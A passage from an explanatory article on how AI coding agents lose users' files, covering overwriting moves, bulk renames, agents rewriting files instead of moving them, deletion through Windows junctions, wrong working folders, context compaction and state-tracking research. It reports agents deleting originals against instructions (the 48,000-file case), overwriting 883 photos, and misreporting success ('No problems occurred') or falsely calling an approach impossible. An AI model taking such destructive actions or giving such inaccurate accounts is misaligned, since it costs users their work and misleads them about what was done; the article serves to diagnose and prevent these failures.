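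The state of the project folder fits the fourth row best. In Kohl and colleagues' version, a wildcard move into an existing folder takes the loose files and leaves the subfolders behind, and Gemini seems to have found the project folder in that state. So `mkdir` may have worked, and the files may have gone to a folder that neither Gemini nor Gupta located. One commenter suggested that Gemini had created the folder one level up and then looked for it in the wrong place. This would explain why Gemini's search failed, but not why Gupta couldn't find the folder.

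Others suspected Gemini CLI's restrictions on working outside the project folder. These could have blocked `mkdir`, but a blocked command doesn't normally make files disappear. Separate moves from a batch script could have overwritten the files without a confirmation prompt, and Vanlightly's retelling describes a series of move commands. Even then, the last file should have survived on the desktop.

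The cause of the loss Gupta reported is therefore unproven. Someone could test the usual explanation by running the same commands in the same version of Gemini CLI on Windows. Searching Gupta's whole disk for one of the missing filenames would have been even more useful, because it could have found the files.

The danger in the lecturer's loop is real regardless of what happened to Gupta, and Windows users can avoid it in much the same way. When a Hacker News user added a backslash to the name of a missing folder, Windows displayed the message "The system cannot find the path specified" and left the file in place.

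### Bulk renames that give every file one name

Files can also overwrite each other when every folder is where it should be. The forum report *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* describes such a loss in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user asked the agent to rename about 883 photos on a Mac, keeping each photo's number, and to leave about 250 other files in the folder alone. The agent left the other files alone but gave all 883 photos the same name, so they overwrote each other until only one file of about 50 kilobytes was left.

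According to the report, the agent had written code for one shell, bash, and run it in another, zsh, which is the default on current Macs. The two are similar enough that most simple commands work in both. They differ in where they put the results of a pattern match. The report doesn't include the script, but a short version might look like this:

```
for f in ToBeNamed_*.jpg; do
  [[ $f =~ ([0-9]+) ]]
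  mv "$f" "bag12_${BASH_REMATCH[1]}.jpg"
done
```

The second line looks for a run of digits in the filename. Bash stores the digits in a variable called `BASH_REMATCH`, which the third line uses to build the new name. By default, zsh stores them in `match` instead, so `BASH_REMATCH` has no value and the shell normally replaces it with an empty string.

| Old name | New name in bash | New name in zsh |
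|---|---|---|
| `ToBeNamed_0001.jpg` | `bag12_0001.jpg` | `bag12_.jpg` |
| `ToBeNamed_0002.jpg` | `bag12_0002.jpg` | `bag12_.jpg` |
| `ToBeNamed_0003.jpg` | `bag12_0003.jpg` | `bag12_.jpg` |

From there, each photo replaces the one before, as in the lecturer's loop. A trailing slash wouldn't have helped, because the agent meant to rename the files. `mv -n` would have given the first photo the wrong name but left the other 882 as they were. `set -u` makes the shell treat an unset variable as an error, so it should have stopped the script before the first rename.

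This explanation is the user's own analysis. Cursor accepted the description and noted the request ID for investigation, but its reply did not report a finding. The explanation is still stronger than the one for Gupta's loss, because it predicts that exactly one photo would survive, and the user found one. Anyone with a Mac can also check how zsh handles the variable.

Cursor's staff advised users to do a dry run first. If the agent puts `echo` in front of `mv`, the shell prints each command instead of running it, and someone can check that all the new names are different. In this case, the list would have shown 883 old names and one new name. Counting the files afterwards would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. The user found no local snapshots, and Cursor's staff suggested recovery software.

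Checking that the new names differ is necessary but doesn't catch every collision. A new name may belong to a file outside the batch, such as one of the 250 that the user wanted left alone. The order of the renames matters too. Suppose a user wants to make room for a new first photo by renaming `photo1` to `photo2`, `photo2` to `photo3` and `photo3` to `photo4`. The new names all differ, but if the agent starts with `photo1`, it overwrites the old `photo2`. It then renames the same picture to `photo3`, overwriting that photo too, and finally to `photo4`, so only the first photo survives. Starting with `photo3` and working backward would save all three, as would first giving every photo a temporary name that no other file has.

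### Moves in which the agent writes the file again

An agent can also "move" a file without a move command by reading it, writing a new file at the new path with the harness's editing tool, and deleting the old one. With `mv`, the contents never pass through the model, but this method requires the model to reproduce every character, and it may drop a comment, tidy a function or shorten a long passage. If it has read only part of the file, it has to invent the rest.

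In *Agent and model consistently misunderstand concept of "moving" code/files*, a Cursor user complained that when asked to move a file or a block of code, the agent would generate a new file, often with quite different contents, and then delete the original. The user was reporting on a version of the editor from August 2025 and had seen this "a few dozen times". When the user told the agent to remove the new file and keep the old one, it tried to do the opposite, running `git rm` on an important script that survived only because the agent had the path wrong.

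In *More deleting my files*, another user asked Cursor to move some files from a subfolder into its parent folder and update any links. The agent tried to re-create the files and then deleted the originals. When it apologized, it listed three files it had emptied, `main.js`, `common.js` and `sound.js`, and said there might be others. The user first wrote that the originals were unrecoverable, but later told Cursor's staff that restoring them was "a non-issue" and that the complaint was about the deletions. The files may therefore have survived in some form, perhaps in Cursor's saved checkpoints, which the staff had suggested using.

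Both reports are one-sided, and neither includes the full list of commands. But they agree on the sequence, and a third user described part of it in *Cursor fails to use mv*. That agent also began by rewriting whole files. When the user told it to use `mv`, the command failed because of what the user called "some 'sandbox'", a restriction on what the agent's commands can do. The restriction doesn't explain how the rewriting started, since the rewriting came first, but a blocked `mv` would give an agent a reason to fall back on its editing tool.

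The wording of the request may be partly responsible. "Move these files and update the links" combines a move, which should leave the contents unchanged, with edits that have to change them, and an agent can do both at once by writing new files. It is safer to move the documents with `mv` and then make small edits, as the third user's agent eventually planned to do. If an edit goes wrong, the rest of the file is still as the user wrote it. Before making any edits, the agent can also check the moved file against a hash of the original, which would no longer match if the agent had rewritten the file.

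Moving part of a file is harder because `mv` works only on whole files. An agent asked to move a function from one file to another will usually write it out again. It could instead copy the lines exactly with a command such as `sed -n '120,180p' old.js >> new.js`, and delete them from the old file only after comparing the two versions.

How much is lost to an error depends on the order of the steps. In the Hacker News discussion, a GitHub Copilot user described an agent that mangled a file in a failed edit. The agent then said it would delete the file and re-create it from memory, but too little of the original remained in its context. If it had first written the new version under another name, it would still have had the mangled file to work from. The user noted that Copilot can easily undo one step of file changes, and tries to make a Git commit before letting it touch anything. An ordinary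 folder of documents may not have either safeguard.

### Merging 474 files into one table

When an agent merges many files into one, the result should differ from the originals, so a byte-for-byte comparison doesn't help. In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, Rajiv describes sending an agent to clean up a folder of personal notes. The agent collected the bookmarks into a CSV file, a table stored as text, and deleted 474 of the original files.

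Rajiv checked the agent's report by counting the deletions in the Git commit, opening four files that the agent had said it would keep, and comparing about eight of the table's 723 rows with the notes they came from. Rajiv found no discrepancies.

Later that night, a separately written extraction program found 196 web addresses that were missing from the table. The first program had taken only the first address in each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. Adding them brought the table to 919 rows, so the version that passed the checks had lacked about a fifth of the addresses. Git's history still held the deleted notes, which made the recovery possible.

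The checks failed because Rajiv picked rows from the table, and the missing addresses had no rows. Every row in the table was correct, so checking them more carefully would have made no difference. The rows he picked all came from notes with a single link, which the program handled properly.

Starting from the notes would have given Rajiv better odds of finding the problem. If all 90 affected notes were among the 474 deleted files, a random sample of eight would have included at least one of them about 82% of the time. He would then have had to look for every address in the note, not only the first. Even if he had found nothing wrong in the sample, there would still have been a sizeable chance of a serious omission. A program can avoid sampling altogether by comparing every address in every note with the table.

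Rajiv later built a small exercise to show what such a comparison needs to cover. It has five invented notes. Two contain the same address, one contains two other addresses, one contains only a written instruction, and one contains both a fourth address and an instruction. A correct conversion must record five links between notes and addresses, although there are only four different addresses, and keep the two notes with instructions in full.

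Totals are not enough to verify this. In one deliberately wrong result, Rajiv replaced one address with another and left all the counts unchanged. In another, the counts and addresses were right, but an instruction was missing from one of the notes. The exercise's checker caught both errors by comparing each result with a list of expected contents that Rajiv had written by hand. If the checker had used the converter to produce that list, it would have repeated the converter's mistakes.

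Someone still has to decide what belongs on that list. Rajiv points out that recovering the 196 addresses did not prove that every useful idea in the notes had survived. A bookmark's address can often be found again, but a comment explaining why the user saved it is original work. If the table has no column for comments, the note still holds the only copy of that comment, even when the table has every address.

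## Links that make originals look like copies

Working on copies protects the originals only if the copies are independent. Suppose the lecturer wants a second folder, `mirror`, where an agent can try out changes to her lectures. To save space, whoever sets it up copies the Word documents but links to the large `figures` folder instead of copying it. Listing `mirror\figures` shows the same filenames a real copy would, but the images are the lecturer's originals, so deleting one there also deletes it from `lectures`.

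On Windows, the link is likely to be a junction. Creating a symbolic link requires administrator rights or developer mode, while creating a junction requires only write access to an empty folder (Microsoft, 2025).

### What recursive deletion does with a link

To delete a folder and everything in it, a program has to go through the entries one by one. In Python, a simple version might look like this:

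```
def clear(folder):
    for entry in os.scandir(folder):
        if entry.is_dir():
            clear(entry.path)
        else:
            os.remove(entry.path)
    os.rmdir(folder)
```

`is_dir()` returns true for a real folder and for a junction or symbolic link to one. When the script reaches `mirror\figures`, it therefore follows the link and deletes the lecturer's images.

A programmer who knows about symbolic links might write `entry.is_dir(follow_symlinks=False)`, which makes the script remove a symbolic link without entering it. This doesn't help with the junction, because Python doesn't treat it as a symbolic link and still reports it as a folder. Python added a separate test for junctions, `is_junction()`, only in version 3.12, released in 2023.

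| Entry in the folder | If the tool recognises links | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hard link to a file | Removes one name, and the data remain under the other | The same |
| Symbolic link to a file | Removes the link, and the file remains | Usually the same |
| Symbolic link to a folder | Removes the link, and the folder remains | Deletes the files in the linked folder |
| Junction | Removes the link, and the folder remains | Deletes the files in the linked folder |

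The second row is usually safe because the operating system removes the link and leaves its target alone. Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions* documents this behavior for the Windows function that deletes files. With a linked folder, the damage happens before the program removes the link, when it lists the folder's contents and deletes each original file it finds.

In the forum post *Project.delete and Windows 10 fall edition*, a user of Gradle, a tool for building software, reported that deleting a folder on Windows 10 removed links to files safely but wiped the contents of linked folders. Gradle's option for following symbolic links was off, as it is by default.

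On Linux and macOS, `rm -r mirror` removes any symbolic links inside `mirror` without following them. But if `mirror/figures` is a link to a folder of images, `rm -r mirror/figures/*` empties that folder, because the shell replaces the `*` with the names of the images before `rm` starts.

Git's developers fixed two faults of this kind in Git. The command `git clean -dfx` deletes every file that Git isn't tracking. Schindelin, in *clean*, noted that Windows users often put junctions in their projects, for example to make development tools available in a subfolder, and said it would be "pretty horrible" if the command followed one and began deleting files there. His change makes Git check whether a folder is a junction before entering it.

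The other fault involved a command that relied on an error to stop it. According to Git's *mingw*, Git deletes a log file and then removes the folders above it, one at a time, until a removal fails. On Linux, removal fails at a symbolic link in the path. The equivalent Windows functions didn't fail there, so an ordinary `git rebase` could remove the link's target. The patch made the Windows version behave like the Linux one.

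A junction can also make a tracked file look untracked. When a user reported that `git clean` had deleted tracked files, Ardill (2017), in *git clean -fdx deletes tracked files*, suggested that junctions might be responsible. This is plausible because Git identifies a tracked file by its path, and a junction gives the file a second path that Git has no record of.

Ordinary software can cause this problem too. The Blender bug report *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences* describes how the 3D graphics program emptied add-on folders that were junctions. Agents add to the risk because they can write a new deletion script for each task, without the fixes that older tools have accumulated.

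### Worktrees in a pnpm project

Claude Code itself has had this fault. It can give each session its own worktree, a separate working folder for the same Git repository, and delete the folder afterwards. pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, fills a project's `node_modules` folder with links, which on Windows are junctions. In issue 29249 on Claude Code's GitHub page, a user reported that Claude Code had followed these junctions when removing a pnpm project's worktrees.

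These junctions mostly lead to downloaded code, which pnpm can fetch again. But in a project with several packages, pnpm can also link the packages to one another, so a junction may lead to source code the user wrote.

Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* confirms that this could happen. Before Claude Code version 2.1.205, removing a worktree on Windows could delete a folder outside it if a subfolder in the worktree contained a link to that folder. Claude Code now deletes only the link. The documentation doesn't establish what happened in that user's project.

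Checking a worktree before removing it doesn't necessarily catch the problem. Claude automatically removes an unnamed session's worktree if it finds no changed files, untracked files or new commits. Git doesn't normally list ignored files as untracked. Git's *worktree remove*, which introduced the removal command, specifies that "Ignored files are not precious." Projects usually tell Git to ignore `node_modules`, so a worktree full of junctions can pass the check.

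### The 48,000-file case

In September 2026 a developer reported a much larger loss on Reddit. The post has since been deleted, but several outlets retold it. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was using Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical data on stock options. He told it to copy the files it needed, make and test its changes on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", where the agent could try out fixes without touching the working files.

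Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. But 614 folders in the mirror were junctions to the developer's working files. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files they led to.

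The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as part of the live project. After the script had finished, the agent told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

The deletion also reached the project's `.git` folder. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026) reports that Git's index survived and still listed thousands of files, but the saved contents and history were gone.

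This is possible because Git stores names and contents separately. The index, `.git/index`, is a single file that records each tracked file's path and a hash of its contents. The contents are in `.git/objects`, along with the commits. `git ls-files` reads only the index, so it can still print every name. `git restore` looks up the hash in `.git/objects` and fails if the data are missing. Craig could still use the hashes to check whether any files he recovered from elsewhere were intact.

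The index may have survived because junctions can point only to folders. If the mirror had its own `.git` folder, with junctions to `objects` and the other subfolders of the real `.git`, the script could have reached those subfolders but not a file like `index`. This is a guess about how Craig had set up the mirror.

All the articles about the case go back to the same post, so their number doesn't strengthen the evidence. InternetUA and 24 Канал, for example, both draw on Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed how many files were lost. Still, Craig's explanation fits the numbers, since the script deleted more than seven times as many files as the mirror held. The log could provide a better test. If the script went through the junctions, the 48,218 live files should normally be logged under paths that begin with the mirror's own. If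 they appear under the live project's paths, the script was probably working in the wrong folder.

It's also unclear whether the agent knew the mirror contained junctions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent mistook the junctions for actual folders, which would mean it had lost track of which files were originals. The French account *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* instead attributes the loss to a script that couldn't recognise certain Windows links. An agent could write such a script by mistake even if it knew the junctions were there, so it may not have lost track of the originals.

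### A missing backup or a missing check

Many Reddit users blamed Craig. According to a bot's summary quoted by InternetUA, commenters concluded that he hadn't followed basic development practices. They told him to push his work regularly to a remote repository such as GitHub, and some suggested recovery software or Windows shadow copies. Antipov reports that Craig admitted he had no current copy in a remote repository.

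The criticism is partly fair. A recent remote copy would have preserved the history and every file he had committed and pushed, and the script could not have reached it through any junction on his disk. It would not have saved files that Git ignored or changes he hadn't committed.

*When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, an unsigned commentary (claudenews, 2026), replies that remote version control is "not the whole lesson". It argues that many developers wouldn't think about junctions until one caused them trouble, and that the tool should make it harder to delete through links. Craig had also told the agent to leave the originals alone, and to follow that instruction, the agent had to find out where they were.

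The commentary recommends clearer confirmation before destructive operations, but a prompt to confirm a clean-up script doesn't show where a folder's junctions lead. Automatic filters have the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues found that in 52 of their 290 reports, a filter classified a command by its text rather than its effect on the disk.

Its other, more useful proposal is that tools should refuse to touch folders that resolve outside the expected workspace unless the user has explicitly allowed it. That would have stopped the script if the task's workspace was the mirror alone, but not if it also included the live project. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files commands can reach, but Antipov points out that on Windows it works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's environment for running Linux.

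### Telling a real copy from a linked one

An agent can't tell whether a copy is independent by comparing file contents. A content hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, so identical bytes always give the same hash. If `mirror\figures` is a real copy of `lectures\figures`, `map.png` has the same hash in both folders. The hashes also match if `mirror\figures` is a junction to `lectures\figures`, because the program then reads the same file twice.

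`diff -rq` is no better here, though it would have exposed the move in the lecturer's first case. It compares each image with itself and reports no differences, which an agent could easily take as proof that the mirror is redundant. File counts and total sizes match for the same reason.

The agent has to check how each path reaches its data:

| What the second path leads to | Same hash? | Does the entry show as a link? | Does it resolve to the original's path? | Same file ID and volume? |
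|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent copy | Yes | No | No | No |
| A hard link | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A symbolic link to the file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool follows the link |
| A file inside a junction | Yes | No, only the folder above it does | Yes | Yes |

The link type is the easiest thing to check for a whole folder. On Linux and macOS, `find mirror -type l` lists all the symbolic links in `mirror`. *Junction v1.07* (Russinovich, 2016) describes a free Windows tool that searches a folder and its subfolders for junctions. The agent has to search from the top folder, because a file inside a junction looks ordinary.

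Resolving a path means replacing every link in it with the link's target. On Linux, `realpath mirror/figures/map.png` prints the image's actual location, and Python's `os.path.realpath()` does the same on Windows, including for junctions. If the result lies outside `mirror`, a deletion there would affect files elsewhere. This check also works when the link is higher up, such as when `mirror` is a link to `lectures`. It doesn't detect hard links, because each of a file's names is a real path.

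An agent can also detect hard links by comparing file identifiers, as long as it compares the volume as well as the inode number or file ID. Python's `os.path.samefile()` compares both and follows any links in the paths. It returns true if both paths lead to the same file. A false result means the files are separate, but their contents may differ, so a copy can replace an original only if `samefile()` returns false and the hashes match.

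Once the agent has found the links, it can remove them before deleting anything else. On Windows, running `rmdir mirror\figures` without `/s`, the option that deletes a folder's contents, removes a junction and leaves the lecturer's images in place. If `mirror\figures` is a real folder with files in it, the command fails, as `rmdir` does on Linux and macOS.

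## How an agent keeps track of where files are

These checks only help if the agent runs them, and an agent that already takes `mirror` for a plain copy has little reason to. An agent usually has no separate table of files, so it works out where things are from its context, which holds the commands it has issued, their output and any folders it has listed. Zhong and colleagues note that a single session can run to hundreds of commands.

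Suppose the lecturer's agent runs `ls lectures` and then `mv lectures/*.docx work/`. Its context now contains a list of 40 files in `lectures`, followed by a command that made the list out of date. The harness doesn't correct the list. To locate lecture 7, the model has to combine the list with the `mv` command and every later command that changed either folder.

### Commands that print too little

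`mv` and `cp` both print nothing when they succeed, so the safe and dangerous versions of the lecturer's task differ in the context only by the two-letter command name. With the `-v` option, GNU `mv` prints a line such as `renamed 'lectures/lecture07.docx' -> 'work/lecture07.docx'` for each of the 40 files, which gives the model 40 more signs that the old paths are empty.

Failures can be just as quiet. A command returns a number called an exit status, which is zero if it succeeded, but a harness that runs several commands together normally gets only the status of the last one. An agent might run this:

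`mv lectures/*.docx archive/ 2>/dev/null; echo finished`

The `2>/dev/null` discards error messages, and `echo` succeeds whether or not the move worked. If `archive` doesn't exist, the model receives the word "finished" and a success status while all 40 files are still in `lectures`. Piping a command's output through `tail` to shorten it can also hide a failure, because the shell then normally returns the status of `tail` instead of the command's.

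The harness can also fail to pass an error on to the agent. In the forum thread *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes*, Cursor's staff confirmed a bug that appears when someone moves or deletes the folder an agent's shell is working in. The next command fails silently or hangs, and the agent gets no message that the folder is gone. An agent can easily trigger this bug by moving or deleting its own working folder while tidying up.

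An agent can easily take the absence of an error as a sign that a command worked. Gemini did this when it assumed its `mkdir` had succeeded and began moving Gupta's files. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### A shell in the wrong folder

Most commands contain relative paths, which the shell interprets from its current folder, so the same command can delete different files depending on where the shell is. According to *If you find Claude Code struggle with working dir*, a note on a programmer's blog, a `cd` command in Claude Code changes the folder for the rest of the session, "which Claude does not expect". The note recommends a setting, `CLAUDE_BASH_MAINTAIN_PROJECT_WORKING_DIR`, that keeps the shell in the project folder. With the setting on, an agent that expects `cd` to last will mistakenly run later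 commands in the project folder.

Suppose the lecturer's agent has taken the safer step of copying the 40 Word documents from `lectures` to `work` instead of moving them. It runs `cd lectures` to check the PDFs. Some steps later it runs `rm *.docx` to delete the duplicates, as if the shell were in `work`. The shell is still in `lectures`, so the command deletes the originals, and it prints nothing.

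| | In `lectures` | In `work` |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believes | 40 Word documents, 40 PDFs | Nothing |
| What is on the disk | 40 PDFs | 40 Word documents, now the only copies |

If the agent then removes the supposedly empty folder with `rm -r`, the lectures are gone, although it copied them first. `rmdir` would fail because the folder is not empty, and the error would reveal the mistake.

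Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, before any deletion would catch this. Some harnesses already show a folder with each result, but it may be the wrong one. In *Shell working_directory ignored in multi-repo workspaces*, a Cursor user with seven projects under one parent folder reported in 2026 that the shell tool ignored the folder the agent had asked for. The user wanted the tool to show the folder the command had actually run in, not the one requested. In *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox*, another user found that choosing a subfolder had no effect inside Cursor's sandbox in an August 2026 version. Showing the wrong folder is worse than showing none, because even an agent that carefully rereads its context will find false information there.

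A user reported a similar problem with Google's Antigravity, another coding agent. The *Bug Report* describes "directory drift", in which the agent reads files or runs commands in projects unrelated to the one the user asked about. The report doesn't establish whether the shell, the harness or the model caused the drift.

### Changes the agent doesn't see

An agent may run a Python script that prints "Prepared 40 files". The output would be the same whether the script copied the files with `shutil.copy(f, "work")` or moved them with `shutil.move(f, "work")`. The agent can find out which by reading the script, but it would also have to read any other programs the script calls. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, which can run a build script hidden in a downloaded component. Such a script could change the user's settings without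 the agent or the user seeing any sign of it.

Other people and programs change the disk as well. The lecturer may notice that she has two sets of Word documents and delete the set in `lectures` to save space. The agent's context still correctly records that it made copies, but its conclusion that `work` is disposable is now false. The same problem can arise when two agent sessions work in the same folder.

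An agent can also lose track of files when it hands part of a job to a sub-agent, a helper with its own context. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on managing long agent sessions, notes that sub-agents return shorter results to the agent that called them. A sub-agent might move the lectures and report only that "the Word files are in `work`", which is true but leaves the main agent unaware of the `mv` command.

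### What compaction leaves out

The same loss happens within a single agent's context in long sessions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Before the window fills, the harness replaces the older part of the context with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes, in a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses trigger compaction at 90 to 95% of the window, though *Slipstream* describes systems that do it well before the window is full.

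Say the lecturer's agent compacts its context after making the PDFs. Beforehand, the context includes these commands:

```
mkdir work
mv lectures/*.docx work/
soffice --headless --convert-to pdf --outdir lectures work/*.docx
ls lectures
```

Afterwards, it might contain this instead:

```
Goal: PDF handouts of the 40 lectures, saved in lectures/.
Progress: The Word files are in work/. All 40 PDFs are in
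lectures/ and open correctly.
Next steps: Fix the title on handout 12, then clean up.
```

This invented summary is accurate, and most people would call it a good one. But it no longer supports some conclusions that the commands did:

| Question | From the commands | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the Word documents? | In `work` | In `work` |
| Are there others in `lectures`? | No, because `mv` took them out | Unknown |
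| Did the agent make the files in `work`? | No, they came from `lectures` | Unknown |
| Can the agent delete `work`? | No | Apparently, since cleaning up is a next step |

If the agent had used `cp`, it could have written the same summary. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on giving agents larger working memories, states the general point mathematically. Let *H* be the full history and *C*(*H*) the compacted version. Because *C* discards information, two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, can have *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). A model that has only the compacted version can't tell which history it came from. Here *H*₁ is the run with `mv` and *H*₂ the run with `cp`, and deleting `work` is safe only after *H*₂.

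One more sentence in the summary would have prevented this: "The agent moved these files from `lectures`, so they are the only copies." But the model has to write that sentence before anyone has asked the question it answers. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) bases its analysis on the fact that a summary can't depend on a request that hasn't arrived. While the agent is still checking PDFs, the title of handout 12 may well seem more important than how the files reached `work`.

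The instructions for writing a summary don't necessarily prompt the model to record a move. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) lists the summary headings that Pi, an open-source harness, gives the model: goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. The model could record the move under "progress" or "critical context", but no heading is specifically for where the files came from.

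Later compactions don't repair the omission. According to *Context Compaction Theory*, Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor all build each new summary on the previous one, so a lost detail stays lost unless the agent finds it again elsewhere. The agent also can't notice the gap by rereading the summary, a point *Beyond Compaction* (2026) makes about errors in summaries generally. A check has to happen while the full history is still available. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found one agent that does this. After writing the summary, its model takes an extra turn to look for critical information that was lost.

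### What the disk can restore

Compaction does less damage when the agent can read the missing facts from the disk. Salle and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and writing programs from scratch. For the two models with large context windows that compacted often enough to judge, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the scores. They attribute this to the work being in files, which the agent could open again. Information that existed only in the context was lost more easily, especially instructions about how to work and what to leave alone.

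The disk shows where a file is now but little of its history. In the PDF example, the agent only needs to list `lectures` to recover. In the page-reference example, both folders have the same 40 filenames, and newer modification times on one set could come from the agent's corrections or from the lecturer editing her own files after the agent copied them. Only the record of commands shows which set is hers and which the agent wrote.

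Some harnesses keep that record. Woolford and Suzuki note that Claude Code gives the model the location of the full transcript after compaction. Salle and colleagues also saved the whole history to a file and gave its location in the summary. This didn't raise scores on any of their three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction task fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Saved histories may still help an agent trace files, because these tasks seldom depended on anything the agent couldn't find on the disk. But an agent won't search the history unless something indicates that information is missing, and the summary of the lecturer's task doesn't.

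Woolford and Suzuki studied a real session in which a lost detail changed what an agent did. A Qwen3.8-27B model working in Pi had found a way to do exactly what its user wanted, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. It then produced a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from the moment before compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods and 15 times with no compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan every time. With the researchers' own method, it kept to the plan about twice as often as with either alternative, one of which was Pi's usual summary.

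The model had stated its decision only in its reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting, and Pi doesn't show that text to the model when it writes the summary. An agent that notes in its reasoning that `work` holds the only copies could lose the warning in the same way. The researchers' method also removes reasoning, but it keeps everything the agent wrote to the user, a short form of every tool call, and a way to search the full session. This is a single case with a fairly small model, and the researchers designed the winning method, but it suggests a way to improve file work. Salle and colleagues tested a method that first deletes old output and keeps the commands, which would preserve the `mv` for longer while adding only a few words.

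### Boxes and swaps

Even with every command in its context, a model has to work out where the files are. Researchers call this state tracking and have tested it with puzzles much like file operations.

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) described seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. Twelve operations followed, each putting an object into a box, removing one, or moving one to another box. After every operation, they asked what each box contained, giving 91 questions for each of 2,200 scenarios. They counted an answer as correct only if it named every object in the box and no others.

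They scored boxes that had changed separately from boxes that hadn't. This matters because each operation affects at most two boxes, so a model can score well overall by repeating the starting state. Flan-T5 and the original GPT-3 mostly did that. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently did better than a strong form of guessing on boxes that had changed. After seven operations on the same box, GPT-3.5 was right in just over a quarter of cases. Models trained on program code did better than those trained mainly on text. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later studied this effect in open models.

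The variant especially close to what agents do added the operation "Move contents of Box N to Box M", which doesn't name the objects. To follow it, a model must already know what is in box N, just as an agent must know what is in `lectures` to tell which files `mv lectures/* work/` moves. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the level of guessing as operations accumulated. When Kim and Schuster trained a smaller model, T5, on this variant, almost all of its remaining mistakes were on questions that involved the unnamed objects.

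These scores are out of date, but the boxes task's lack of a copy operation still matters. Each object is in one box or none, so a model never has to decide whether something that appeared in one place has left another. The lecturer's agent does have to decide this, and she could lose her files if it gets it wrong.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a more abstract puzzle, in which a model reads instructions for rearranging three or five objects and gives their order after each step. They generated a million sequences of 100 steps, trained small models on most of them, and then examined their internal activity to see how the models reached their answers.

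The researchers found no evidence that the models update the order one step at a time, which is the obvious method. Some models combined neighbouring steps in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, just as *a* × *b* × *c* × *d* can be worked out as (*a* × *b*) × (*c* × *d*). Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so a few rounds are enough for a long sequence. Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar pairing method for the rest. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to roughly the length they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped steeply on longer ones. The researchers leave open whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

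Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the box task again in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, this time to study the internal activity of larger models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the locations of objects from CodeLlama-13B's internal activity just before it answered. The probes were right almost 90% of the time for the box in the question, where guessing would give 50%, but less than 30% of the time for the locations of all the objects mentioned. The model apparently doesn't keep an up-to-date record of every box and collects the relevant facts only when a question requires them.

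They also found that the model handles removal by marking an object as gone from every box. This works in the original task because no object is in two boxes. So they wrote 300 scenarios in which two boxes each held an object of the same name and an instruction removed one of them. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the other one too in 56% of cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%.

With files, this would be like deleting `work/lecture07.docx` and concluding that `lectures/lecture07.docx` is gone too. An agent that believed this might create a replacement and overwrite the original. However, neither model is recent, and both had to complete a sentence immediately, without the reasoning that current agents do before they act.

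### How current models do

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) provides results for much newer models. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a list of changes to some variables and asks for their final values. The changes come in four types, which have rough equivalents in file work:

| Type of change | Example | Closest file operation |
|---|---|---|
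| Set once and never altered | `x = 4` | Writing a file that nobody changes |
| Replace with a stated value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Overwriting a file with known text |
| Change using the old value | `x = x + 5` | Adding a line to a file |
| Take another variable's value | `x = y` | Copying or renaming one file over another |

Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the first two types. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Copies and renames belong to the hardest type, because the result depends on what the other path held at that moment.

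An ordinary clean-up is far shorter than this. The lecturer's files move once, while 10,000 tokens would hold roughly a thousand of the benchmark's shorter instructions, almost all of which could affect the answer. A long agent session may contain far more text, but most of it is program output that doesn't change where anything is. The results are more worrying for tasks such as a bulk reorganisation with hundreds of interdependent renames. In that case, the agent would do better to list the folder or write a program that works out the final paths than to follow the chain itself.

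Wording also affected the results. Smaller open models did much better when the same changes were written in a format familiar from another benchmark than as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells. A score on boxes or variables is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model will do with shell commands.

### Why the agent gets it wrong

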